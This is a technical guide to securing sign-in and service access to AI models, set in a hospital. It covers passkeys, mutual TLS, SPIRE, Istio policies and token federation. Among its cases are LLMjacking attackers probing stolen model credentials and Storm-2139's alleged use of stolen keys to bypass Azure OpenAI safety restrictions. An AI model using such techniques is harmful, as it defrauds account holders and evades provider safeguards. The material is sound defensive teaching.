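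Finally, the engineers need a way to sign in when the identity provider fails. The usual arrangement is two emergency accounts that don't depend on the normal sign-in system or on any one person's phone. Each account should have its own hardware key, and the hospital should keep the two keys in separate safes. These accounts bypass ordinary sign-in rules, so any use should alert several people at once. The engineers should test the accounts on a schedule so that they find any broken key before an emergency.

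### Enrolment and later sign-ins

MFA shows that the person signing in controls the devices and secrets registered to an account. It doesn't establish who the account holder is or whether they are a doctor. The hospital checks both when it hires someone, by examining their passport and professional registration. NIST calls this identity proofing and grades it on a separate scale from the three authentication levels.

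Registering a passkey links the clinician's identity check to their later sign-ins. If the hospital checks the clinician's passport one day and emails a registration link the next, anyone who reads that email could register their own passkey under the clinician's name. The system would then accept that person's sign-ins as the clinician's. The hospital can avoid this by having the clinician register the first passkey in person, when staff check the passport.

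### OpenAI's rules for its cybersecurity models

OpenAI requires strong sign-in for access to certain AI capabilities. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now also called Daybreak Access, gives vetted security specialists models that refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining software flaws into a working attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. An account with access to the specialised model is therefore an obvious target for theft.

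On 30 April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* announced an optional setting for personal ChatGPT accounts, which also covers its coding tool Codex. The setting requires passkeys or security keys, disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions and alerts the user to each login. From 1 June, OpenAI made it compulsory for individuals in the programme who used its most capable and permissive cybersecurity models. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on, the shared sign-in for all their applications, included phishing-resistant authentication.

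At that stage a synced passkey was enough. In July OpenAI announced that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September or return to default model access, as Mitchell reported. In August OpenAI described the rule as covering all individual Daybreak accounts. It later extended the deadline for existing individual members to 1 October 2026.

Members now need a paid plan, Advanced Account Security and at least one physical key that meets FIDO2, the technical standard behind passkeys. The private key must be impossible to export. During registration, the physical key must also supply signed information about its model (attestation) so that OpenAI can verify the type of device. OpenAI currently excludes two FIDO2 keys by name, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

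Members may keep synced passkeys for ordinary sign-in and choose separately which hardware keys to use for Daybreak. An account with a hardware key may therefore still have sessions that began without it.

The stricter sign-in also makes account recovery stricter. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* tells users to register at least two sign-in methods and store a set of single-use recovery keys. Entering a valid recovery key starts a 48-hour wait before the user can get back in. Support staff can't reset a password or add a sign-in method, so an attacker gains nothing by deceiving them. However, a user who loses every key may lose the account permanently. An individual can accept that risk, but a hospital can't accept it for the only account that administers a clinical system, so it needs emergency accounts.

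OpenAI also treats identity proofing and sign-in as separate requirements. According to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, the company announced checks of government identity documents in April 2025, long before it required hardware passkeys. OpenAI can suspend a member's access if the account's security settings no longer qualify, even if the member is still identity-verified. To regain access, the member must correct the settings, verify their identity again and go through another review. Repeating the identity check is sensible because the account could have changed hands while its protection was off.

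Forrester objects that someone has to buy, ship and replace hardware keys, that people with limited dexterity or vision may find them hard to use, and that they may be unavailable in some countries. Availability has improved a little. Jadhav (2026), in *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries*, reports that Yubico extended its OpenAI bundle to countries including Egypt, Japan and Mexico. Forrester suggests software passkeys with secure syncing and continuous checks as a more convenient alternative. But syncing lets the private key leave the device, so the key's safety then depends on the account that syncs it.

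Forrester also points out that programs couldn't run unattended if every call to a model required a tap on a security key, but without that requirement, a thief can use a stolen session. This exposure exists wherever a system accepts a session or token in place of a new sign-in, including at the hospital, although Forrester considers it unique to OpenAI.

People and services in approved organisations can call the models with an API key from an enabled project, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI also requires calls to GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, to come from a network address on an allow-list.

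The hardware rule applies to individuals, who can normally apply only for Daybreak Blue, the less permissive of two tiers. With Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, barely more than without it. The model that completed 95.0% is in Daybreak Red, which OpenAI offers to approved organisations under separate onboarding requirements. Much of the protection for the most permissive models therefore depends on how well those organisations manage their own sign-in and guard their project keys.

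## Certificates for services that call a self-hosted model

The hospital's nightly batch service can't tap a security key, so it proves its identity to the gateway with a client certificate and the matching private key. Because the hospital runs both the service and the gateway, it can choose who issues the certificates, what names they contain and where they are checked.

### What a client certificate contains

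The certificate authority (CA) signs all the fields of a client certificate together, so changing any of them invalidates the signature.

| Field | In the batch service's certificate | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|---|
| Name | spiffe://hospital.example/ns/batch/sa/nightly-summaries | The access policy includes this name |
| Public key | The public half of the batch service's key pair | It verifies a signature that the caller makes during the connection |
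| Validity | A start time and an end time | The current time falls between them |
| Permitted use | Identifying a client, but not signing other certificates | The use covers client authentication |
| Issuer | The hospital's CA for services | The issuer leads back to a CA that the gateway accepts |

The name is a SPIFFE ID, which identifies a workload (a running program, such as a container or a scheduled job) in a standard format. The part directly after "spiffe://" is the trust domain, which covers every program that gets its certificate from the same issuing system. The rest follows the conventions of Kubernetes, the platform that runs the hospital's containers. "batch" is a namespace, or named division of the platform, and "nightly-summaries" is a service account, a non-human account whose permissions the program uses.

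A certificate doesn't need to be kept secret, because no one can authenticate with it without the private key. The limit on permitted use stops the batch service from acting as a CA and signing a certificate in the gateway's name.

### The mutual TLS handshake

Ordinary TLS proves only the server's identity, so mutual TLS adds a request for the client's certificate. With TLS 1.3, the current version, the batch service connects to the gateway like this:

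1. The batch service sends a fresh random value and its half of a key exchange. The gateway replies with its own random value and half, and both sides calculate the same temporary encryption keys. They encrypt everything after this point, including the certificates.
2. The gateway sends a certificate request, which lists the kinds of signature it accepts and may name the CAs it accepts. It then sends its own certificate and a signature made with its private key.
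3. The batch service checks the gateway's certificate, name and signature, so that it doesn't send patient notes to an impostor.
4. The batch service sends its client certificate, with any intermediate certificates that link it to the trust anchor, the CA certificate from which the gateway accepts chains.
5. The batch service uses its private key to sign a hash of all the messages so far, and sends the signature.
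6. The gateway verifies the signature with the public key in the client certificate. The signed messages include both random values, so a signature copied from an earlier connection fails.
7. The gateway follows the chain from the client certificate to the trust anchor, verifying each CA's signature and checking the dates and permitted uses.
8. The gateway reads the SPIFFE ID and looks for it in the access policy.

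TLS doesn't specify which client names a server should accept, so software can complete the first seven steps and skip the last. TLS also lets a client answer the certificate request without a certificate, and lets the server continue anyway. The engineers must choose the setting that requires a certificate, because many servers also have one that only requests it.

In TLS 1.3, the client finishes its part of the handshake before it can detect whether the server accepted its certificate. A rejected client can therefore briefly seem to have connected, and the error may appear only when it tries to read a reply.

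When all eight steps succeed, the gateway has verified that the caller can use the private key for that certificate. The name in the certificate is only as reliable as the CA's checks on who requests each certificate.

The handshake doesn't show that the program is working as intended. If an attacker takes over the batch service through a flaw in its code, the handshake still succeeds. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* for its Triton model server therefore advises operators to validate the contents of requests, even those from authenticated and authorised callers.

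A valid certificate doesn't entitle its holder to use the model. Istio is a widely used system that adds mutual TLS to services, and its *Security Best Practices* warns that mutual TLS alone lets anyone with a valid certificate reach a service. In the hospital, the program that publishes the canteen menu might have a certificate from the same CA as the batch service, so mutual TLS alone would let it reach the model too.

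### How a program gets its first certificate

A program has to prove its identity to get its first certificate, and that seems to require some other secret. An engineer could put a long-lived private key in the batch service's container image, the package Kubernetes starts it from, but anyone able to download the image could then copy the key.

SPIFFE, a set of standards for naming and authenticating programs, has an implementation called SPIRE that avoids the stored secret by checking facts about the program and its machine. A SPIRE server signs certificates for the trust domain, and a SPIRE agent runs on each machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process:

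1. An engineer registers the batch service with the server. The entry contains its SPIFFE ID, the properties that the program must have (its Kubernetes namespace and service account, for example) and the agent or group of agents that may serve it.
2. The agent starts and collects proof of its machine's identity. On a rented machine this might be a document from the cloud provider. On the hospital's own hardware it could be a private key in a security chip.
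3. The agent sends this proof to the server, which verifies it and issues the agent a certificate of its own. SPIFFE calls this node attestation.
4. The server sends the agent the registration entries assigned to it. For each one, the agent generates a key pair and requests a certificate, which the server signs. The agent stores the results.
5. The batch service starts and connects to the agent through a local socket, a channel that only programs on the same machine can use. It presents no password.
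6. The agent gets the caller's process number from the operating system, then uses it to look up the program's properties. This is workload attestation.
7. The agent compares those properties with the registration entries and gives the batch service the matching short-lived certificate and private key.

*Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) points out that the local socket has no sign-in by design. This is sound only because the agent and the program run on the same machine, where the operating system can identify the process at the other end.

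Attestation still requires each agent to start with a copy of the server's CA certificates. The certificates aren't secret, but they must be genuine, or the agent could connect to a false server. If nothing else can identify a machine, SPIRE can use a join token, a secret that works only once.

The agent checks how Kubernetes started the program, not what its code does, so anyone with permission to start a container under the "nightly-summaries" service account can get the batch service's certificate. The hospital should restrict that permission as tightly as access to a private key. Adding the container image to the required properties further limits which containers can get the certificate.

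### What an attacker who controls the host can still obtain

An attacker who gains full control of the machine that runs the batch service can copy the keys and certificates that the agent there holds for every program assigned to it. The attacker can also keep getting new certificates, because the agent identifies programs by querying the operating system, which the attacker now controls. A security chip may prevent anyone from copying the machine's own key, but the attacker can still use the key on that machine. Short certificate lifetimes help mainly after the hospital has regained control of the machine, when any stolen copies soon expire.

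The attacker can't get every name in the hospital, because the server sends each agent only the entries assigned to it. The damage therefore depends on how the engineers registered the programs. If they assign the gateway's entry to every machine in the cluster, an attacker on any of them can obtain the gateway's certificate and use it to reach the model server. It is safer to run the gateway on its own machines and assign its entry only to those.

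Segat describes an experimental plugin that issues certificates only to machines that pass a check by Keylime, a tool that uses a security chip to detect changes in a machine's software. The plugin could cut off a machine after an intruder installs something on it. The machine might still pass the check if the intruder misuses approved software instead.

### The checks built into model servers

vLLM isn't the only model server whose built-in checks leave gaps. The table compares it with Ollama and Triton, and mentions gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs that some model servers offer alongside ordinary HTTP.

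| Model server | Built-in check on callers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | None on the local API | The whole local API |
| vLLM | One API key, if the operator sets it | HTTP paths outside /v1, /v2, /inference and /cohere; the optional gRPC port |
| Triton | Optional mutual TLS for gRPC; optional shared secrets for groups of commands | Any group of commands without a secret |

According to Ollama's documentation, its API keys authenticate callers to the company's hosted service at ollama.com and have no effect on the local API. If the owner of a local server has signed in to the hosted service, the server authenticates all requests for hosted models on the owner's behalf, including those that arrive through the local API. A stranger who reaches the server may therefore be able to run hosted models on the owner's account.

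vLLM requires the key for /v1/score but not for /score, which performs the same kind of task. Paths added by plugins are also open unless they fall under a protected prefix or the plugin has its own check. The protected paths all share one key, so if the operator allows callers to load adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, a caller with the key to request a summary can also load an adapter.

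Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, the manual for a server based on vLLM, describes the API key as basic protection and recommends adding TLS. vLLM's `--ssl-cert-reqs` option can make the server require a client certificate, but it doesn't provide a list of permitted names, so the server would accept the canteen program's certificate as well as the gateway's.

Triton can divide its commands into groups and require a secret header for each group. The example in NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* protects the commands for managing models and leaves the inference commands unrestricted. NVIDIA labels this feature a beta. NVIDIA lists TLS options only for gRPC, so a secret sent over plain HTTP is unencrypted. Encryption and mutual TLS for gRPC are off by default, and NVIDIA recommends turning them on if no gateway or proxy protects the server.

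Triton's designers expected a gateway to handle access control. Seldon's *Secure Model Endpoints* likewise leaves authentication for Seldon Core 2, a product for serving models, to a gateway or service mesh. Its worked example denies requests that lack an access token.

### The batch service from start to finish

A service mesh is a set of centrally configured proxies that handle connections between programs. Istio, an open-source mesh, uses a proxy called Envoy. In its traditional setup, each program has its own proxy, known as a sidecar, in the same pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together). Network rules redirect the program's connections through the sidecar, which handles the certificates, so the hospital doesn't have to change vLLM or the batch program.

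The check has to happen at the receiving end. According to Istio, an attacker who has taken over a program can tamper with or bypass that program's sidecar, but can't bypass the sidecar of another pod.

The hospital also has programs on older servers outside Kubernetes, so it uses SPIRE to issue all its certificates and Istio to check them. On a normal night:

1. Kubernetes starts the batch service on a machine whose agent has the right registration entry. The sidecar connects to the agent's socket and gets the certificate for spiffe://hospital.example/ns/batch/sa/nightly-summaries.
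2. The batch program sends a plain HTTP request to the gateway. Its sidecar intercepts the request and opens a mutual TLS connection to the gateway's sidecar.
3. The gateway's sidecar completes the handshake, compares the request with the access policy, and passes it to the gateway.
4. The gateway sends the request to the model server over another mutual TLS connection, using its own certificate. The model server's sidecar has a policy that admits only the gateway's name.
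5. vLLM produces the summary, which returns over the same two connections.

The policy for step 3 is short:

```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-nightly-batch
  namespace: models
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: model-gateway
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["hospital.example/ns/batch/sa/nightly-summaries"]
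    to:
    - operation:
        methods: ["POST"]
        paths: ["/v1/chat/completions"]
```

The `selector` applies the policy to the gateway. The `principals` line contains the SPIFFE ID without its "spiffe://" prefix, and the last two lines limit the batch service to one method and one path. The web application needs a similar policy with its own name. If several policies of this kind apply, a request only has to match one of them.

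Adding a dash before `to` would split the policy into two separate rules, one letting the batch service use any path and the other letting any caller use the chat path. This is because, according to Istio's *Authorization Policy*, a request needs to match only one rule, and a rule without a source allows any source.

If no ALLOW policy applies to a program, Istio admits every request that no other policy denies. An engineer who deletes the last ALLOW policy to cut off the batch service, for example, would open the gateway to every caller. To prevent this, the hospital should permanently keep a policy with an empty specification (`spec: {}`), which makes Istio refuse any request that no other policy allows.

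The policy names the path to allow because a list of forbidden paths is easier to get around. In Istio's example, a policy denies /data/secret. A request for /data//secret doesn't match, so the proxy lets it through, and an application that treats two slashes as one returns the secret. A rule against vLLM's /update_weights path could fail in the same way. If a proxy and an application interpret an exact ALLOW rule differently, a legitimate request usually fails, and someone will notice.

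Istio also has a newer ambient mode, which replaces the sidecars with one shared proxy on each machine. This shared proxy works at the level of connections, so it can check who is calling but not which path they request. Path rules require an additional proxy, called a waypoint. Waypoints ignore policies that use `selector`, so the hospital would have to rewrite the policy above with `targetRefs`, which identifies the protected service directly.

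According to Istio's *Security Model*, an attacker who takes over a program with a sidecar can also steal the sidecar's private key and use it elsewhere. In ambient mode, the attacker can still send requests as the batch service, but its identity is harder to copy because the key is outside the pod. However, the shared proxy holds the keys of every program in the mesh on its machine, so a flaw in that proxy would expose them all.

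### Mistakes that let other callers in

Some proxies check a certificate's chain but not the name in it. If the gateway does this and trusts the CA that issues Wi-Fi certificates to ward workstations, the infected workstation described earlier can connect with its own certificate. Daily use doesn't reveal the mistake, because legitimate callers also have valid certificates. An engineer can detect it by connecting with a valid certificate that has the wrong name. The faulty gateway returns a summary, while one with a correct policy returns error 403, the standard refusal.

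Permissive mode can leave the gateway open to callers with no certificate. Istio's proxies use this mode by default and accept both mutual TLS and plaintext connections, which lets engineers move services over gradually. In Istio's *Mutual TLS Migration*, a test program with no sidecar can send plaintext requests until the engineers switch the receiving namespace to strict mode, after which its requests fail.

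Istio's documentation is inconsistent about how much permissive mode protects. The migration guide warns that, by default, the proxy does not authenticate or authorise plain traffic, but *Security Model* states that it enforces applicable policies on plain traffic too. The policy above should refuse a plain request because the request has no certificate name to match. For the same reason, a policy that only denies certain named callers may let the request through. The hospital should switch to strict mode as soon as every legitimate caller has a certificate. Until then, Istio's traffic dashboard shows which programs still receive plain connections.

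A load balancer in front of the gateway can also give an intruder a way in. Load balancers often end the TLS connection, check the client certificate, and forward the caller's name in an HTTP header, such as Envoy's x-forwarded-client-cert. Because the header is ordinary text, an intruder can enter the batch service's name and receive its access if the gateway can be reached directly or if the load balancer passes on headers written by callers. The gateway's log might then show the batch service making requests at noon, or requests that don't appear in the load balancer's log.

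The load balancer should delete any such header that arrives from outside before adding its own. The gateway should accept the header only over a mutual TLS connection from the load balancer. Alternatively, the load balancer can forward the encrypted connection without decrypting it, so the gateway's proxy performs the handshake and no header is needed.

A proxy can also protect one port while the model server listens on others. Triton accepts HTTP and gRPC requests by default and also publishes usage statistics. vLLM's optional gRPC server has no authentication and listens at the same address as its HTTP server. vLLM also relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose communication service accepts connections without authentication and may listen on every network interface, even when the model runs on a single machine.

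An Istio sidecar captures most incoming connections on any port, but engineers can exclude ports. Istio's *peer authentication* reference also shows how to turn off mutual TLS for one port while the rest of a program stays in strict mode, and this exception is easy to forget. A port scan from a ward workstation would reveal these ports. A model server handling more requests than the proxy has logged is another sign that some requests bypass the proxy.

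If the hospital uses a stand-alone proxy on the same machine as vLLM, it should make vLLM's HTTP server listen only on 127.0.0.1. In either arrangement, the hospital should turn off interfaces it doesn't use and add a network rule that blocks the remaining ports. According to Istio, a new network rule may not affect connections that are already open, so the engineers may need to restart the proxies after adding it.

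The calling service can fail to verify the model server's identity. Within the mesh, Istio's proxies verify it automatically. If the model server runs outside the mesh, engineers have to configure the gateway's proxy with the CA and server name to expect. Without these settings, the gateway could send patient notes to an impostor. An engineer can test the settings by directing the proxy to a server with the wrong name and confirming that the connection fails.

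### Choosing a certificate authority and counting the cost

The batch service's certificate should come from a private CA, which the hospital runs for its own services. A public CA, the kind that web browsers trust, issues certificates to anyone who can prove control of a domain name. If the gateway accepted chains from a public CA, anyone with a domain could pass the chain check, and only the name check would keep them out. Public CAs also publish the names they certify in open logs, don't issue certificates for SPIFFE IDs, and have been phasing out certificates for client use. The web application's server certificate can come from a public CA. Browsers already trust public CAs, so the hospital doesn't have to configure every clinician's device.

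A private CA's signing key needs protection because anyone who steals it could issue a certificate in the gateway's name. By default, the SPIRE server acts as its own CA. The hospital can instead connect it to an existing CA through a plugin and keep the topmost CA's key offline. The SPIRE server still needs strong protection because it can sign certificates for any program in the trust domain.

Mutual TLS itself should add little delay. The client sends its certificate alongside messages that TLS 1.3 already requires, so the handshake needs no extra round trip. Each new connection requires an extra signature and some verification, but later requests on the same connection do not. A language model usually takes seconds to write a summary, so clinicians are unlikely to notice the delay.

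The proxies probably add more overhead than the cryptography. Each of the batch service's requests passes through a sidecar four times on its way to the model, and every sidecar uses memory. Istio rates the operating overhead of sidecars as high and that of ambient mode as low. These ratings are not measurements, so the hospital should time its own requests with and without the proxies.

SPIRE also takes staff time. The hospital must maintain the server and its database, keep the registration entries accurate, and run an agent on every Kubernetes machine that hosts an identified program, as SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* specifies. Segat says that after the initial setup, one engineer can manage thousands of certificates through a few configuration objects, but this describes the design, not a measured workload. A small hospital team would notice the setup most.

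A hospital that ran all its programs in one Kubernetes cluster could probably do without SPIRE, because Istio includes its own CA. By default, a sidecar presents a token from Kubernetes, and the CA issues a certificate only for the identity in that token. This also avoids a stored secret and gives the engineers one fewer system to maintain. However, the program that runs Istio's CA also configures the proxies, so an attacker who takes it over can issue any certificate and change any policy.

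## Replacing API keys at hosted model services

The quickest way to connect the hospital's batch service to a rented model is with an API key. An engineer creates the key in the provider's console and pastes it into the program's settings, and the translated leaflets come back that night. A year later, the same key may also be in the build system, on an old laptop and in a message to the contractor, and it works from all of them.

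Some API keys never expire, including those for Anthropic's Claude models, according to the company's *Workload Identity Federation*. If a nightly job and a test script share a key, the provider can't tell their requests apart. Microsoft warns that a key for Foundry, its service for hosted models, gives full access to the resource and can't be limited to particular users or actions.

### The evidence on stolen credentials

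Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking for the theft of access to language models. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes the first case. Attackers broke into a server through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and copied cloud credentials from it. They then tried to use Claude models through the victim's Amazon account.

The attackers' script could test credentials for ten AI services without sending a model a real question. On Amazon's service, it requested an answer of impossible length. An error about the length confirmed that the credential gave access to the model, whereas an "access denied" error would have suggested that it didn't. The attackers also checked whether the victim was recording prompts. Sysdig found signs of a reverse proxy that lets many people use a pool of accounts without seeing the credentials. This suggested that the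 attackers meant to sell access.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) has the best measurements of this abuse. Over several months, the company counted more than 85,000 requests from attackers to Amazon's model service, including 61,000 in three hours on 11 July 2024, or five to six a second. About 95% of the prompts were for role-play. One user appeared to be a student in Russia, where sanctions had cut off legal access.

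Sysdig calculated its dollar figures rather than taking them from actual bills. Brucato assumed that a thief used the full quota of 500,000 tokens (the units of text providers charge for) every minute, at an average of $0.016 per thousand. That costs $8 a minute in one region, or $46,080 a day across four of Amazon's regions. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, calls this figure a modelled worst case. Sysdig later estimated over $100,000 a day by assuming a more expensive AI model.

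By 2026 the resale of access to unprotected servers had become a business. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), citing other researchers, describes a marketplace that sold this access through Telegram and Discord. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in the campaign between December 2025 and January 2026. The attacker in Clark's 2026 case also used an open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool. The campaign and Clark's case are evidence of demand for other people's computing time, but they don't measure how often thieves steal keys.

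Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 concerns stolen API keys. Microsoft sued ten people in a US federal court in Virginia in December 2024 (CyberScoop, *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*). Microsoft accused them of using customers' keys to reach Azure OpenAI, which offers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, and of generating thousands of harmful images.

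According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group collected credentials that customers had left publicly exposed. In an amended complaint, Microsoft named the main developers of the tools that bypassed the service's safety restrictions and alleged that one defendant's software also used what appeared to be stolen Google keys. These are one party's allegations in a civil suit, but if they are right, each image request reached the provider under an honest customer's name.

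The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 put keys for many providers at risk at once. LiteLLM is a gateway library that lets a program call models from different companies through one interface. It needs a working credential for each company, so malicious code inside the library can read them all. After a compromise like this, an organisation has to replace every key the library could reach, because it can't easily tell which ones somebody copied. Short-lived tokens would make the clean-up easier, although malicious code could still use the current token while it ran.

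The hospital can't tell from this evidence how likely a theft is. Sysdig sells security products, and it can count only the attacks it sees. The stronger reason to replace keys is that doing so is now easy at several providers.

### Workload identity federation at Anthropic

With workload identity federation, the batch service can access the model without a stored API key. Kubernetes can give each program a signed identity token that names the program's service account. The batch service sends this token to the model provider, which exchanges it for a short-lived access token. The identity token has the same format as the ID token from a clinician's sign-in, with claims such as iss, sub and aud.

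Suppose the hospital rents Claude directly from Anthropic. An administrator first creates three records in Anthropic's console:

| Record | The hospital's entry | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The exact iss value in the cluster's tokens, and the cluster's public keys | Lets Anthropic verify who signed a token |
| Service account | leaflet-translation | Gives the program a non-human identity at Anthropic, with no password or console login |
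| Federation rule | Subject `system:serviceaccount:batch:nightly-summaries`, an audience reserved for Anthropic, and a one-hour lifetime | Decides which tokens from the issuer may act as the service account |

Anthropic normally fetches the public keys from the issuer's web address. If the hospital's cluster isn't reachable from the internet, the administrator can upload the keys instead, and must upload new ones whenever the cluster changes its signing keys.

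Each night the exchange works like this:

1. Kubernetes writes a signed identity token to a file in the batch service's container, and replaces it well before it expires.
2. Anthropic's software library, which runs inside the batch service, reads the file. It sends the token to Anthropic with the IDs of the rule, the service account, the organisation and the workspace, a division of the customer's account with its own rate limits.
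3. Anthropic verifies the signature and compares the claims with the rule. It considers only the rule that the request names and doesn't search for another that might fit.
4. Anthropic confirms that the service account belongs to the rule's workspace, then returns an access token.
5. The library attaches the access token to each translation request. It first tries to replace the token two minutes before expiry, and reports an error if an attempt fails with 30 seconds left.

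By default, the access token has the same permissions as an API key for that workspace. Federation changes how the batch service proves its identity and how long a stolen credential works, but it doesn't by itself reduce what the service is allowed to do.

Two limits determine how long the access token lasts. One is the lifetime in the rule, which can be anything from 60 to 86,400 seconds and is 3,600 by default. The other is twice the time left on the identity token. Anthropic applies whichever is shorter, with a minimum of 60 seconds:

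```text
access token lifetime =
  max(60, min(rule lifetime, 2 × time left on identity token))
```

With the default rule of 3,600 seconds, the results are:

| Time left on the identity token | Twice that time | Access token lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 seconds | 6,000 seconds | 3,600 seconds |
| 600 seconds | 1,200 seconds | 1,200 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Anthropic says the second limit stops an access token from outliving the identity behind it by more than a small margin. In the middle row, the access token works for 600 seconds after the identity token expires. The margin is longest when the identity token has half the rule's lifetime left, so a one-hour rule allows at most 30 minutes, and a 24-hour rule, the longest Anthropic permits, allows up to 12 hours. A shorter rule lifetime is therefore safer, and it adds no work for the engineers because the library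 renews the token automatically.

Anthropic notes that the exchange is only as trustworthy as the system that signs the identity tokens. As with certificates, this means also trusting anyone allowed to start containers under the batch service's account. An intruder inside the real container can also read the token file and make the exchange.

### How a broad rule admits the wrong program

A rule can match the exact subject of a token or, with an asterisk at the end, any subject that starts the same way. One misplaced asterisk can let in programs that the engineers never considered:

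| Subject in the rule | Programs that match |
|---|---|
| `system:serviceaccount:batch:nightly-summaries` | Programs that run under the batch service's account |
| `system:serviceaccount:batch:*` | Every program in the "batch" namespace |
| `system:serviceaccount:batch*` | Those, plus programs in a "batch-test" namespace where the contractor tries out software |
| `system:serviceaccount:*` | Every program with a service account in the cluster, including the one that publishes the canteen menu |

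The canteen program presents a genuine, validly signed token. Under the last rule, it can name the rule and the service account in its request and receive an access token as leaflet-translation. The batch service keeps working, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. An engineer can find it by attempting the exchange from a second program, which Anthropic should refuse.

The rule should also check the token's audience. Otherwise, if the batch service sends identity tokens to the hospital's rota system, whoever runs that system could forward one to Anthropic and use the model under the batch service's identity.

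OpenAI offers the same kind of exchange. Its documentation gives an example using GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software and gives each job a signed token naming the code repository and branch. A rule for `repo:my-org/my-repo:*` accepts jobs from every branch of that repository, possibly including an unreviewed experimental branch. The example therefore adds a second condition that requires the main branch, and OpenAI issues its own token only if every condition matches. OpenAI recommends exact matches over broad patterns.

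### Client certificates at OpenAI

OpenAI also lets customers require client certificates on API requests, using the mutual TLS handshake described earlier. The certificate is an additional check. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, each request still needs a bearer credential, which can be an API key or a short-lived access token. If the hospital rented its second model from OpenAI, it would set up the check in this order:

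1. An administrator uploads the hospital's trust anchor. This has no effect on requests yet.
2. The administrator can add a filter that limits which names OpenAI accepts in certificates from that CA.
3. The administrator activates the trust anchor for one unimportant project. From then on, requests in that project must present an accepted certificate.
4. The engineers send test requests from every expected program to mtls.api.openai.com, the web name that OpenAI uses for these connections. Each program must present any intermediate certificates itself, because OpenAI doesn't fetch missing ones.
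5. If the tests succeed, the administrator activates the anchor for other projects or for the whole organisation.

Stopping after step 1 is an easy mistake because the certificate appears in the settings and requests with a certificate succeed. However, requests without one also succeed. A better test is to send a valid API key without a certificate, which OpenAI should reject with the error `certificate_required` once the check is active.

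Without a filter, the canteen program's certificate would pass here too. OpenAI's filters can read the list of names in a certificate, and a URI entry in that list is where a SPIFFE ID goes. A filter for the batch service could therefore be:

```text
subject_alt_names.exists(san, san.type == URI &&
  san.value == "spiffe://hospital.example/ns/batch/sa/nightly-summaries")
```

An exact comparison is safer than accepting every name ending in "hospital.example", for the same reason that an asterisk is risky in a federation rule. The administrator should also choose a long-lived CA certificate as the anchor, because OpenAI rejects one that expires within a day. The administrator is also responsible for replacing the anchor, since OpenAI doesn't check whether a CA has revoked a certificate.

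When the check is active, a thief who finds the hospital's API key in a public code repository can't use it without a certificate and its private key. But the filter doesn't tie a key to a particular certificate, so if two programs in the same project each hold an accepted certificate, either can use a key copied from the other.

OpenAI's mutual TLS doesn't work with Private Link, its private route for customers on Azure, so a customer has to choose between them. If the main worry is a copied key, the certificate is probably the better choice, because a private route identifies only the network. Federation with signed identity tokens doesn't depend on the mutual TLS addresses, so it might work over a private route, but the hospital should test that before relying on it.

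### OpenAI's certificate exchange

OpenAI has a beta feature that replaces the API key in this arrangement with a short-lived access token. OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates (beta)* sets out the steps (X.509 is the standard format for certificates):

1. The administrator activates a trust anchor, as before, then creates a provider record that takes one stable fact from each certificate, such as its common name. OpenAI calls the result `openai.subject`.
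2. A mapping links one exact subject to one service account in one project. OpenAI tells customers not to leave the mapping's conditions empty, since an empty mapping doesn't require any particular subject.
3. The batch service connects to mtls.auth.openai.com with its certificate and asks for a token. The request contains no API key or other secret.
4. OpenAI returns an access token that lasts at most an hour and never longer than the certificate.
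5. The batch service calls the model at mtls.api.openai.com with the access token and an accepted certificate.

The hospital can't use its existing certificates for this exchange because the feature doesn't support certificates that carry SPIFFE IDs. It could issue ordinary certificates instead, but it would probably be simpler to have SPIRE issue signed identity tokens, which OpenAI accepts through its other form of federation.

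OpenAI checks the access token and the certificate separately in step 5. The batch service would normally present the certificate it used in step 3, but OpenAI would also accept a different certificate that meets the same policy. If the token turns up in a debugging log that the canteen program can read, and the canteen program has its own accepted certificate, it can send the token with that certificate and get the batch service's access.

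### Tokens that work only with one key

A bound token fails without the private key for which the provider issued it. There are two common standards for this.

RFC 8705 (2020), an internet standard, binds the token to a client certificate. When the program requests a token over mutual TLS, the token server records a hash of the program's certificate in the token's `cnf` (confirmation) claim. When the API receives the token, it hashes the certificate used on that connection and compares the two hashes. The canteen program's certificate has a different hash, so the API rejects the stolen token.

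The disadvantage is that a token stops working when the program changes its certificate. If the hospital's certificates last an hour, the batch service must get a new token each time it renews its certificate.

DPoP, which RFC 9449 (2023) defines, needs no client certificate. Its full name is Demonstrating Proof of Possession.

1. The program generates a key pair and signs a short statement, called a proof, when it requests a token.
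2. The token server puts a hash of the program's public key in the token.
3. For each API request, the program signs a new proof that includes the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token.
4. The API verifies the signature, and checks that the key matches the one in the access token and that the proof fits the request.

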